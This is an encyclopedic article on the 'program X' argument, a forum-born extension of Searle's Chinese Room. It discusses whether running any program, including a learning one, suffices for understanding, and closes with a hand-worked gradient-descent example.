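# The "program X" argument: could a learning program run without any understanding?

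## The Chinese Room and what it means to run a program

The program X argument, in the philosophy of mind, concerns whether running a computer program could be enough by itself to produce understanding. Program X stands for any program that supposedly produces understanding, including a learning algorithm. According to the argument, a person could carry out X by hand and still understand nothing, so running X is not enough. The name comes from two threads on Physics Forums, an online science discussion board. The argument extends the much more famous Chinese Room argument by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025).

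### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, set out the Chinese Room in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which printed more than two dozen commentaries alongside it. His target was a view that he named strong AI: that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains how people understand. He had no quarrel with what he called weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. (Some writers now use "strong AI" for machines that match or exceed human abilities. Searle's term is about understanding, and he was happy to imagine a machine with perfect output that had none.)

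Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by shape, so he can follow them without knowing what the symbols mean. The people outside then give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response. Without his knowledge, they call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program". Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody reading his answers can tell them from a native speaker's.

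Retellings often leave out that the same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To a reader outside the room, his English and Chinese answers are equally good, but he understands the English words and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean. The example therefore compares a clear case of understanding with what looks like a clear case of its absence in the same person.

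Ten years later, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) gave a simpler version, with baskets of symbols and a rule book in place of the three batches. Someone hands in a string that means "What's your favorite color?" Searle follows the rules and, without knowing that the exchange is about colours, hands back a string that means his favourite is blue but he also likes green.

Searle does everything a computer would do in running the program, and he does not understand Chinese. He concludes, against strong AI, that no other computer understands Chinese just by running that program either. He extended the point to all programs, writing that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. The program X argument relies heavily on that phrase. Strong AI also claims that programs explain human understanding, and Searle was more cautious about this. He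 said he had not shown it to be false, only that nobody had given any reason to believe it.

Searle's conclusion does not rule out thinking machines, since he regarded brains as machines. He also left open whether only biological things can think, calling the question "up for grabs". His target was strong AI, whose supporters, as he described them, say that a computer with the right program must be thinking, not just that it might be, because running the right program is all there is to thinking. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and most of the dispute since has been over whether the room is one.

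### What running a program involves

The room is supposed to be a computer with a person in it, and its parts do correspond to those of a computer. A program is a list of exact instructions, and the processor is the part of the machine that carries them out. Stored data is information the instructions use, such as a dictionary or a table of prices. Working memory holds intermediate results while the program runs, like the carried digits in a long sum.

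| In a computer | What it does | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Fixes which step comes next | The English rule book |
| Processor | Carries out each step | Searle |
| Stored data | Supplies information for the steps | The baskets of Chinese symbols |
| Working memory | Holds intermediate results | Scratch paper |

The comparison is a natural one. The British mathematician Alan Turing used it to explain digital computers when "computer" was still a job title for a person who did calculations. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a human computer who follows fixed rules from a book, may not depart from them, and has as much paper as he needs. The machine's "store" corresponds to the paper, both the sheets for calculation and the pages of the rule book. Its "executive unit" performs the individual operations, and its "control" makes sure the instructions are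 carried out in the right order. In the room, Searle acts as the executive unit and the control, and nearly everything else is the store.

Turing's sample instructions are as mechanical as those in Searle's rule book. One is to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. Another is to go to the instruction in position 6707 if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise to continue with the next instruction. A person can carry these out without knowing whether the numbers stand for wages, chess pieces or Chinese characters.

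In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing used the term "paper machine" for a program that a person carries out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists the idea among the precursors of Searle's room. Turing wrote a paper machine for chess. The person carrying it out, the operator, follows written instructions and produces strings such as "N–QB7", and need not know how to play chess, or even that the strings are moves in a game. This raises the question of whether the operator, or the operator together with the instructions and the paper, knows how to play. The answer is less clear for chess than for Chinese, because the moves are good ones and can win a real game, whatever the operator takes them to be.

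Searle can speak of any program because, as Turing stressed, digital computers are universal. Given enough storage and time, one of them can mimic any other, and a person with rules and paper can do the same. Turing calculated that a hundred sheets of paper, with fifty lines of thirty digits each, hold about three times as much as the Manchester computer of his day. Running a modern program by hand would take an absurd amount of paper and far more than a lifetime, but it would need no new kind of step.

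The work can also be divided among many people. The Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, writing as Anatoly Dneprov, described this in his short story *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961). In it, 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians spend a Sunday in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. Each one does a small operation on a number and hands on the result; the narrator cuts each number to its first four digits. After about four hours they go home bored and baffled. The next day their professor, Zarubin, tells them that they had been the parts of a Soviet computer called the Ural, and that together they had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, although none of them knows any Portuguese. The Georgian delegation had been the memory unit and held the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar, and the Russian team had the dictionary.

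The last word of the translation came out as gibberish because a student had got fed up and left early. Nobody on the field could have noticed the mistake, since they didn't know there were any words.

Zarubin argues that the game proves machines do not think. One delegate objects that single neurons don't think either, and that a thought is produced by many of them together, which is an early form of what philosophers now call the systems reply. Zarubin dismisses this with a joke about superthoughts hanging in the air over the stadium. His case is also an easy one, because few people would say that translating a sentence with a dictionary and some grammar rules takes much understanding. Searle picked a harder case, a program whose answers nobody can tell from those of a person who understands.

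### From syntax to semantics

Searle later put the point as an argument with three premises, which rests on a distinction between syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, while semantics is what the symbols mean. It is easy to apply the rules without knowing the meanings. For example, anyone can see that "every blick is a dax, Tom is a blick, so Tom is a dax" is good reasoning without knowing what a blick is.

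The premises, in the version that Searle gave in 1990, are these:

1. Computer programs are formal, that is, syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, that is, semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.

He concludes that programs neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

Searle argues that programs are formal because the 0s and 1s in a computer can stand for anything the user likes, and the same program can run on any material able to carry it. In principle, someone could build a computer out of old beer cans, wire and windmills. A critic might answer that a program running on a real machine is more than syntax, because it is a physical process with heat, currents and effects of its own. Searle agrees. But strong AI, as he defines it, treats the hardware as irrelevant, so its supporters cannot appeal to the hardware.

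Searle treats it as obvious that minds have contents. When he thinks about an election, words go through his head, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that, on the usual reading, the room is meant to support this premise. Searle's own account is less settled. In the 1990 article he says that the room demonstrated the premise and, a few lines later, that the premise is at one level true by definition. If it is true by definition, the room only illustrates it, and a critic can fairly ask why anyone should accept the definition. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected along these lines in the same issue of the magazine, accusing Searle of assuming what he had to prove. If the room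 is instead the evidence for the premise, the argument depends on what the room shows.

MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015), a set of course excerpts from Searle's article, includes a further example he used to answer the Churchlands. Suppose he gets bored in the room and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone looking in through the window decides that they are predictions about the stock market. Searle thinks there is no limit to the ways people could interpret the symbols, and so the symbols have no meaning of their own. This is hard to deny if the symbols are considered only as shapes. It is less clear that a long and varied conversation in Chinese could be read from start to finish as a sensible game of chess, and Searle does not try to show that it could.

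### Programs that learn

Searle's first target was a group of programs written at Yale in the 1970s by Roger Schank and his colleagues. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, which Schank and Robert Abelson described in 1977. SAM answered questions about stories, including questions whose answers the story did not state. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, and so did the program. If he is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, the answer is yes. SAM could answer such questions because it contained a "script", a structured description of what normally happens in a restaurant, which is why the first batch of symbols in Searle's room is called a script. Schank's team wrote SAM's script, so any knowledge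 SAM had about restaurants came from people who already knew about them.

A learning program builds up much of its stored data itself. It changes that data in response to examples or feedback, so it may later respond differently to the same input. For example, each time a user marks a message as junk, a junk mail filter adjusts its record of which words appear in junk. Next week it may block a message that it would have let through today, even though nobody has rewritten the program.

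A learning machine can seem contradictory, because its rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, yet learning appears to change them. Turing answered in 1950 that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser rules that hold for a time. He offered the Constitution of the United States as a parallel, presumably because ordinary laws are passed and repealed under it. Turing thought the practical way to build a machine that could hold a conversation was to write a program that simulates a child's mind, which he hoped would be mostly blank paper, and then educate it. He also predicted that the machine's teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

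Today's language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much closer to Turing's pupil than to SAM. Programmers write the instructions for the arithmetic and the training, but almost everything a model can do with restaurants, or with Chinese, depends on its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them. Nobody wrote a restaurant script, and nobody can simply open the model and read one. In most cases the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so the learning is over before the conversation starts. SAM handled a few questions about simple stories, whereas by 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, language models could write poems, college-level essays and computer programs, and could pass entrance exams for graduate schools. Their successors can do a good deal more.

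Searle considered neural networks and thought they made no difference. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who do the work of the network's nodes and connections. None of them understands Chinese, but he allowed that "with appropriate adjustments" the whole system could give correct answers. His argument there compares many people working at once with one person working alone, and he is surely right that this difference doesn't change what they compute. He says much less about the adjustments. In the original room, programmers had worked out the right rules in advance. In a trained network, the adjustments come from learning, and a reader who agrees that SAM understood nothing about hamburgers may still wonder whether a system that learned from an enormous number of examples is different.

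## The program X argument and what it assumes about understanding

Someone who gives up on SAM can still hope that a better program would understand. The program X argument is meant to apply to any better program, including one that learns.

### Bob and the robot

The argument comes from Tisthammerw, a Physics Forums user who was a computer science student at the time and defended it at length in two threads. *Can Artificial Intelligence ever reach Human Intelligence?* included a poll, which yes won 51 to 39. quantumcarl started the other thread, *Can computers understand?*, with a summary of the Chinese Room and a request for comments. That thread was active after Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, since one participant explains an absence by a trip to Biloxi to help after the storm.

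Tisthammerw's most persistent opponent, who wrote as moving finger, defended strong AI. Another opponent, TheStatutoryApe, objected that Searle had designed his room so that the man inside was bound to fail, because he had no contact with the things the Chinese words referred to. TheStatutoryApe suggested that a machine with senses, the right hardware and the right program might do better. Tisthammerw answered this objection with program X.

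In its fullest version, the argument starts with a robot that has cameras, microphones and a computer of any design. The robot runs program X, defined as the right program for producing literal understanding. Bob then replaces the part of the computer that carries out the program. Using a rulebook with the same instructions as X, he performs the same logical and arithmetical operations on strings of binary digits as the part he replaced, without knowing what the strings stand for. The robot moves its limbs and gives the right output, just as before. If X is a program for Chinese and someone asks Bob what a Chinese word means, he says he has no idea. Tisthammerw concludes that even the right program, in a robot, is not enough for understanding, but says the argument has some evidential value and is not a rigorous proof.

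TheStatutoryApe pointed out that a man working through the manuals might need weeks for a single chess move, and a robot that needs weeks to step out of the way of a car is not behaving "just as before". Tisthammerw responded by making the man a savant who can process enormous amounts of information very fast. This solves the speed problem but weakens the argument. Readers are sure that Bob understands nothing because they can imagine being Bob, and it is much harder to imagine being someone who does billions of operations a second.

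Tisthammerw also tried other versions. In one, the man in the room works through the program of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and writes down "Pawn to Queen's Four" without knowing what is going on. This is Turing's paper machine with a stronger chess program. In another, Bob is a cyborg who has memorised the rulebook, and whose mechanical eyes send the digits straight to his mind. He makes the right sounds and movements, but according to Tisthammerw he neither understands nor sees anything. If the argument rules out understanding, it seems to rule out sight as well.

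Searle had already put himself inside a robot to answer a critic, so the placeholder X is the more important change. Searle's room begins with a program that gives perfect answers. A critic can agree that this program only imitates understanding, and still hope that another program with equally good answers and better inner workings would understand. The program X argument rules out this reply, because X is by definition the program with the better inner workings.

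### A placeholder for every program

Tisthammerw never numbered the steps. They make most sense as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that assumes the opposing view and derives a contradiction from it:

1. Assume that there is a program X that makes whatever runs it understand Chinese.
2. X is a list of exact instructions, so Bob can run it by hand.
3. Therefore Bob, while running X, understands Chinese.
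4. But Bob, while running X, does not understand Chinese.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so there is no such program.

Mathematicians use placeholders like X all the time. To prove that there is no largest whole number, suppose that there is one and call it N. N + 1 is also a whole number, and it is larger, so N was not the largest. The proof covers every whole number without referring to a particular one, because it relies only on N being a whole number.

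If someone shows that SAM does not understand hamburgers, it doesn't follow that no program understands anything, because SAM may have failed for reasons peculiar to SAM. The inference is like noticing that 9 is odd and not prime, and concluding that no odd number is prime.

The program X argument avoids that mistake as long as steps 2 and 4 rely only on properties that all programs share. Step 2 does, since a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program. Step 4 is less secure. N + 1 is larger than N for every N, but nobody has seen X or can check what running it would do to a person.

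One reason to believe step 4 is that the instructions in any program tell Bob what to do with some digits, and he can follow them without knowing what the digits mean. But this shows only that Bob can run X without understanding Chinese beforehand. Step 4 says that he doesn't come to understand it by running X, and a supporter of strong AI who thinks that running X is enough for understanding would say that he does. Most people who imagine themselves in Bob's place are confident that he wouldn't. That confidence is reasonable, even if it comes from imagining a task far shorter and simpler than X.

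Some objections in the threads were about whether Bob might pick up the language anyway. quantumcarl noted that Chinese characters began as drawings, so Bob might guess that one shows a man beside a house, and proposed Finnish or Hungarian as a fairer test. Tisthammerw offered to stipulate that Bob has a learning disability. TheStatutoryApe argued more generally that the thought experiment would fail if anyone could arrange the room so that the man came to understand Chinese. Tisthammerw correctly replied that the thought experiment was a counterexample. Under step 1, running X is enough for whatever runs it to understand. A single case in which Bob runs X without understanding Chinese would refute that, even if he would have learned some Chinese in other cases.

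The wording of the argument raises another problem. In the fullest version, program X is any program that would produce understanding if someone ran it, but a few lines later Bob runs it and there is no understanding. Taken literally, the story contradicts itself, and the contradiction has nothing to do with strong AI. Someone could use the same reasoning to conclude that no drug cures malaria, by defining D as a drug that cures malaria and then saying that Bob took D and still had malaria.

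Elsewhere Tisthammerw writes that X would "allegedly" produce understanding, which repairs the definition. X is then a program that somebody believes would produce understanding, and Bob's case tests that belief. A reductio can also keep the stronger definition, as step 1 does, because it aims for a contradiction. Both versions need a reason for step 4 that does not depend on how anyone defined X. A blood test would provide such a reason for the drug, but for X the reason comes from imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Searle's method as testing a theory about what creates understanding by imagining what it would be like to do what the theory prescribes.

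The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the Chinese Room argument in three lines. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run a program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. The second premise is too weak if "a program" means one particular program, because strong AI needs only one program that works, and it might be a different one. The argument requires that Searle could run *any* program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese. The main improvement in the program X version is that its placeholder makes this requirement explicit.

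Both versions prove less than they may seem to. Denying strong AI in this form means only that, for every program, there could be something that runs it without understanding. This leaves open whether something else that runs the same program does understand. The Encyclopedia reports that Searle drew the stronger conclusion that programming a computer could not produce real understanding, but his own ignorance of Chinese is not enough to establish that.

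### What Bob's case refutes

How much more the argument needs depends on what a supporter of strong AI says about running X. The strongest position, the operator claim, is that running X makes whatever runs it understand. This is false if Bob runs X without understanding, but nobody in the threads defended it. When Tisthammerw remarked that the two sides had at least established that Bob doesn't understand, moving finger agreed but argued that Bob's conscious mind is a component of program X, not what runs it.

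People usually say that the whole computer runs a program, including its memory and stored data, not just the processor. If "whatever runs X" similarly means Bob together with the rulebook and the rest of the robot, then the assumption in step 1 does not imply that Bob would understand, and step 3 does not follow.

A supporter of strong AI can therefore still hold the creation claim, that running X makes something understand, though not necessarily the operator, because this is compatible with Bob's ignorance. To refute the creation claim, the argument needs the further premise that if anything in the story understands Chinese, Bob does. Tisthammerw supports this premise by saying that a second mind produced by a man and a rulebook sounds like magic, but moving finger, who accepts the systems reply, rejects the premise.

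Others agree with Searle that the program is not enough and say that understanding also requires something else, such as a body, a learning history or the right hardware. This is the extra-condition claim. Bob's case doesn't count against it, because anyone who accepts it already denies that running X is sufficient. Searle himself accepted a version of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his original argument rests partly on the claim that brains cause minds. A computer that ran the right program and met the extra condition might understand. Searle's argument is nevertheless reputed to refute the idea that computers can think. In *Searle's Chinese Box*, Hauser (1997) calls it an *ignoratio elenchi*, a proof of the wrong thing, when it is used to support that conclusion.

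Tisthammerw wanted to rule out at least some extra conditions. The robot has cameras and microphones, and X includes learning algorithms, so the scenario already includes a body and learning in some form. The main thing missing is the chip, and Tisthammerw asks why that would make a difference if Bob performs exactly the same operations. Tisthammerw also asks whether the processor has to be metal, or needs a certain chemical, an inscription or a magic ball of yarn.

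These are awkward questions for someone who thinks that a chip could understand and Bob's robot could not. But they assume that only the operations matter, which Searle could not have accepted. He thought that brains understand because of their physical powers, and that beer cans performing the same operations would not understand. The assumption may also prove too much. If somebody wrote out the workings of a brain as a program, Bob could run that program too, and by the same reasoning the brain would not understand anything.

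TheStatutoryApe asked Tisthammerw why the right hardware and software should be enough for a human but not for a computer, and predicted that the answer would be a soul. Tisthammerw did believe in souls, based on a direct awareness of free will, but considered the belief irrelevant to the argument. It seems relevant here, because anyone who thinks that people understand and Bob's robot does not must accept some difference between them, whether a soul or the chemistry of neurons. Accepting such a difference makes it harder to ridicule people who look for one between Bob and a chip.

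### The charge of begging the question

moving finger had a standard response to all this, which was that Tisthammerw had not shown the absence of understanding and had simply asserted it. The Churchlands had made much the same complaint about Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. In Tisthammerw's case the complaint is half right.

Tisthammerw's answer was to ask Bob. That is a reasonable way to settle whether Bob knows Chinese, since people normally find this out by asking, and there is no reason to think he is lying. But moving finger objected to the broader statement that "no real understanding is taking place", which covers the robot, the rulebook and everything else in the story, and Bob can speak only for himself. So the charge fails against step 4 but succeeds against the broader statement, at least until Tisthammerw gives a good reason to think that nothing except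 Bob could be doing the understanding.

Tisthammerw's second answer was that Bob's ignorance is part of the story, so an opponent has to show that such a story is logically impossible. But moving finger thought the burden of proof was on anyone who says that no Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer, which can run any program) could be conscious or understand.

Tisthammerw has a point about the burden of proof, since a counterexample to strong AI only has to be possible, and nobody has to build it. But a story can sound possible without being possible. An inattentive listener would notice nothing wrong with a story about a clerk who finds the largest whole number and writes it down. If the creation claim is true, a story in which X runs and nothing at all understands contains a similar hidden impossibility, so insisting that the story is possible assumes that the creation claim is false.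 The milder story, in which Bob himself does not understand, has better support because it agrees with what people know about following instructions they don't understand.

### Two senses of "understand"

Much of the disagreement was about what "understanding" means. Tisthammerw uses it to mean that a person actually knows what the words mean, in the sense of perceiving their meaning or being aware of it. The same post defines consciousness as having at least one of sensation, perception, thought or awareness, so a being that understands in this sense must be conscious. Participants in the threads call this awareness sense of understanding "TH-understanding", after Tisthammerw.

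moving finger uses the word in a functional sense, in which understanding is a matter of having the right information and being able to process and use it. Perception gets the same treatment. To perceive is to acquire, interpret, select and organise information, and if a computer with a camera does that, it perceives, whether or not it is conscious of anything.

Definitions of "understand" did not clearly support either side. When TheStatutoryApe posted a list of ordinary definitions, moving finger observed that none of them mentioned consciousness. quantumcarl then posted an encyclopedia entry in which one example of understanding a language is being able to *consciously* reproduce what a message conveys. The same entry suggests that a person who correctly obeys commands in Swahili understands Swahili, but it does not extend this to computers, because most people would not want to say that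 a machine understands simple commands just because it reacts to them properly.

The best argument for the functional sense of understanding was an analogy with arithmetic. Tisthammerw had asked whether a Chinese speaker would still understand anything after being knocked unconscious. Perhaps not, moving finger replied, but an unconscious person can't add two numbers either, and nobody infers that adding requires consciousness, because a pocket calculator can do it. Adding and consciousness go together in people because of how people work, and the same could be true of understanding and consciousness. This is a good reply to the example of the unconscious speaker, but it leaves open whether understanding really is like addition, which was their original disagreement.

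Searle would not have accepted that the calculator understands. In a passage from the 1980 paper that appears in *Can Computers Think?*, he says that people speak only metaphorically when they say adding machines and automatic doors understand things, and that a programmed computer literally understands as much as those machines do, which is "exactly nothing". He says the computer's understanding is zero, unlike his own understanding of German, which is partial.

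Searle's figure of zero for the computer's understanding looks too low in the functional sense. SAM worked out that the man with the burned hamburger didn't eat it, and a system that can do that has at least a little of what the functional sense requires. Zero makes sense only if getting the answer right is not, by itself, any degree of understanding. But Searle doesn't use "understanding" in quite the same sense as Tisthammerw. He objects that the computer's symbols are not about anything, and a person could agree with that without having any view about consciousness.

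### True by definition?

Much of both threads was a dispute over the sentence "understanding requires consciousness". Tisthammerw held that it was analytic, or true because of what its words mean, like "bachelors are unmarried", while moving finger held that it was synthetic, meaning that its truth depends on how the world is.

moving finger argued that anyone could win an argument in this way. Define a unicorn as a carnivorous animal, and "all unicorns eat meat" becomes true by definition. Another example was a definition of understanding that required three heads. Tisthammerw answered that three heads would be an eccentric requirement, whereas most people in a Gallup poll would recognise the awareness sense as what they meant by understanding. moving finger objected that a popular vote does not decide the truth. This is so, but a poll is a sensible way to find out how people use a word.

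The participants also disagreed about method. The participant moving finger wanted to treat "understanding requires consciousness" as a hypothesis, derive predictions from it and try to falsify them. Settling the matter by definition, in moving finger's comparison, was like debating how many teeth a horse has. Tournesol, another participant, asked how anyone could test for understanding without first knowing what the word meant. Counting a horse's teeth is easy because everyone already agrees on what a tooth is, so Tournesol's question is a good one.

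The two sides eventually agreed that "TH-understanding requires consciousness" is true by definition, but later in *Can computers understand?* they were still disputing whether a definition can be true or false.

Even if Tisthammerw is right that understanding requires consciousness by definition, this establishes only that an unconscious machine does not understand. We cannot use the definition to find out whether a particular machine is unconscious, just as we cannot use the definition of "bachelor" to find out who is married. moving finger recognized this, dismissing as a waste of time the question of whether an unconscious agent could have TH-understanding, but taking seriously the question of whether a computer could. On moving finger's view, a Turing machine might in principle be conscious, whether it was built from silicon, pipes, or paper and wooden sticks.

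Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and Stuart Eisenstadt had argued in *A Chinese Room That Understands* (2002) that nobody can settle whether computers understand without a definition of "understand" that provides a test. The functional sense provides one fairly easily, since we can check what a system is able to do. The awareness sense does not, except perhaps for the person whose awareness is in question. This is a serious drawback for experiments, but it doesn't make the awareness sense meaningless. An unresponsive patient either is or is not aware of what the doctors are saying, even when their tests cannot show which.

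### What the argument yields in each sense

Bob's honest "no" is stronger evidence about understanding in the awareness sense than in the functional sense. In the awareness sense it is nearly decisive about Bob, because if he were aware of what the Chinese words meant, he would hardly say that he had no idea. In the functional sense he could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Hauser along these lines: people who understand a language normally know that they do, but not necessarily, so it might seem to Searle that he understands nothing when he does.

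moving finger made the same suggestion about a man who has memorised the whole rulebook. He understands Chinese and is not conscious of the fact. Tisthammerw took this to mean that the man knows what the words mean without knowing what they mean, and called it illogical. It isn't, if the first "knows" is about what the man can do and the second is about what he is aware of. Abilities and awareness do sometimes come apart. People with blindsight, a condition that can follow damage to the visual part of the brain, can often point to a light that they say they cannot see.

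Bob seems to lack understanding in the functional sense as well, so the operator claim fails in both senses. Suppose the robot receives a message in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. Bob works through the rules, and the robot gives a sensible reply. If the rules tell it to leave, it walks out with Bob inside, and he doesn't know why. If the rules reach him by post and the robot is across town, he doesn't know that anyone is in danger. The information in the message doesn't influence Bob's own plans or anything he could say in English. The cyborg Bob with the memorised rulebook is a harder case, because the rules control his own legs. He would run from the fire without knowing why, and someone who uses "understand" in the functional sense could fairly say that something in him understood the warning.

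The robot as a whole, however, gives the same output as before by the same operations, according to the story. If it had the information and abilities that the functional sense requires when it had a chip, it still has them with Bob inside, provided that he is fast enough. The argument therefore cannot refute the creation claim in the functional sense, because whatever understanding of that kind X produced before is still there. In *Can computers understand?*, moving finger asked how a perfectly simulated process differs in any significant way from the original. For abilities, it is hard to name a difference, since a perfect simulation of adding two numbers produces their sum, which is the purpose of adding them.

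The question is more serious for awareness, because a system might do everything an aware person does without being aware of anything. The argument does count against the operator claim about awareness, but the creation claim still needs the premise that there is no awareness in the story apart from Bob's. That premise does not follow from the definition of TH-understanding. Bob's case also provides no evidence about whether a chip, a body or a learning history would make a robot aware.

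moving finger defended the robot in both senses at different times. In one thread the reply to Tisthammerw was that the system might understand Chinese without being conscious. In the other it was that the man and the rulebook do create a separate consciousness. Only the second reply contradicts Tisthammerw, who could have accepted the first and lost nothing except the exclusive use of a word.

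## Whether adding learning changes the argument

Tisthammerw included learning algorithms in program X, but some participants in the threads thought that a room like Searle's could not accommodate them. A man with a fixed rule book always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas people who understand a language keep learning. If that is why the room seems to lack understanding, the intuition may not apply to a program that learns.

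### The static room

TheStatutoryApe made this objection in *Can computers understand?*, calling the room's program "completely static". Such a room could only parrot a new word, and it might not remember a visitor's name from one question to the next. TheStatutoryApe compared it to a wooden cabinet with a chute. A visitor drops in a ball with a question printed on it, and the ball rolls along two rails that gradually spread apart. Each question's ball is a different size, so it falls through at a different point and hits a mechanism that releases another ball with the answer printed on it. TheStatutoryApe thought the room was fundamentally the same device with far more questions.

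The cabinet is a physical lookup table. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, says that reading Searle's Chinese room as a lookup table is a misunderstanding. Searle meant his argument to cover any program, and SAM, the program he used as an example, was not a lookup table.

A static room would also fail one of Searle's own conditions, that nobody can tell its answers from a native speaker's. A native speaker can repeat a name heard five minutes earlier in a conversation, and can use a new slang word once someone has explained it. Along these lines, moving finger argued that a room as limited as TheStatutoryApe's would fail a proper Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

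Some of the confusion comes from Searle's wording. His 1990 version mentions baskets and a rule book but no pencil, and *Can computers understand?*, by moving finger, notes that Searle had not made clear whether the room could acquire new understanding, which would take "a dynamic database and dynamic program". In the 1980 paper, however, the man has pencils and scratch paper. He can copy a visitor's name onto a slip of paper, in characters he cannot read, and the rules can tell him when to copy it out again. The room can therefore store a new name and use it later without the man knowing that it is a name.

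TheStatutoryApe said that a room with memory and learning would no longer be Searle's room and would come much closer to understanding. In *The Chinese room is a trick* (2004), the computer scientist Peter Kugel is more confident. He accepts that there is no understanding in the room, but blames a defect in how it simulates a computer and says that understanding appears once the simulation is fixed.

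Any repair to the room has to be something a computer can do, or it wouldn't help defend the claim that computers can understand. But a person with enough paper could do it too, so Searle can repeat his argument from inside the repaired room. Kugel could still be right that the repaired room as a whole understands, but his diagnosis gives no reason to expect the man inside to notice the difference.

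Another forum participant, neurocomp2003, made a related complaint about Tisthammerw's remark on the magic ball of yarn, saying that Tisthammerw seemed to imagine a programmer writing logical "if this, then do that" rules, whereas adaptive learning is more like the way a child learns. This is a real difference from SAM, but somebody still has to write the rules for learning, and those are as exact as any of Schank's. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) quotes three pioneers of the field, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, as saying that researchers who build neural networks design or evolve rules for changing the strengths of the connections.

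### Educating a machine

The comparison with a child goes back to Turing (1950), who had a practical reason for it. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that at that rate, sixty people might finish a program for an adult mind in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. He thought programming a child's mind and then teaching it would be quicker.

Turing's simplest method of teaching used rewards and punishments. He defined a punishment as a signal that makes the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward as one that makes them more likely to. He pointed out that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He had tried the method on a child machine of his own and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

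Bob could run this child machine by hand. Suppose each possible action has a card with a number that determines how often the machine performs it. When a punishment signal arrives, Bob rubs out the number on the card for the most recent action and writes a smaller one. He could do this for the machine's entire education without learning anything it was taught or feeling any of the punishments.

Rewards and punishments alone would be a slow way to teach. Turing noted that the information they convey cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given, and that a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a language. In his example, the machine stores two facts: that the teacher says "Do your homework now", and that everything the teacher says is true.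 It infers that it should do its homework, and it is built to carry out automatically any order it accepts in this way.

This may look like a machine that has outgrown its rule book, since a sentence it acquired from outside now controls what it does. But the rule book always contained an instruction to act on any order with that status. The same applies to programs that rewrite their own instructions. Let *s* stand for everything written down at a given moment, including stored facts, weights and any instructions that the program can change. A fixed rule *F* takes the current input together with *s*, and determines both the output and the new *s*:

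(output, new *s*) = *F*(input, *s*)

Learning changes *s* and leaves *F* alone, as with Turing's temporary and lasting rules. Bob needs *F* in ink and *s* in pencil.

Turing also recommended giving a learning machine a random element. For example, to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can try the numbers in order or pick them at random until 81 turns up. With a random element, *F* no longer determines exactly what happens next, but it still determines what to do with the result of each random choice, so Bob can make those choices by rolling dice.

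### Training a network by hand

Modern networks mostly learn by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights. A network with a single weight, *w*, can show how this works. It multiplies its input *x* by *w* to make a prediction. Suppose the input is 2, the correct answer, or target, is 6, and the weight starts at 1. The prediction is then 2, which is 4 too low.

The program measures how bad a prediction is with a number called the loss, here half the square of the error:

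loss = ½(*wx* − target)²

The slope of the loss is how quickly the loss rises as *w* increases. Here it is (*wx* − target) × *x*, which is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. A negative slope means increasing the weight will reduce the loss. The program multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight, so the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. It then repeats the calculation with the new weight.

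| Round | Weight | Prediction | Target minus prediction | Added to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.44 | 0.288 |
| 4 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.864 | 0.1728 |

Each round removes four tenths of the remaining distance between the weight and 3. After ten rounds the weight is about 2.988.

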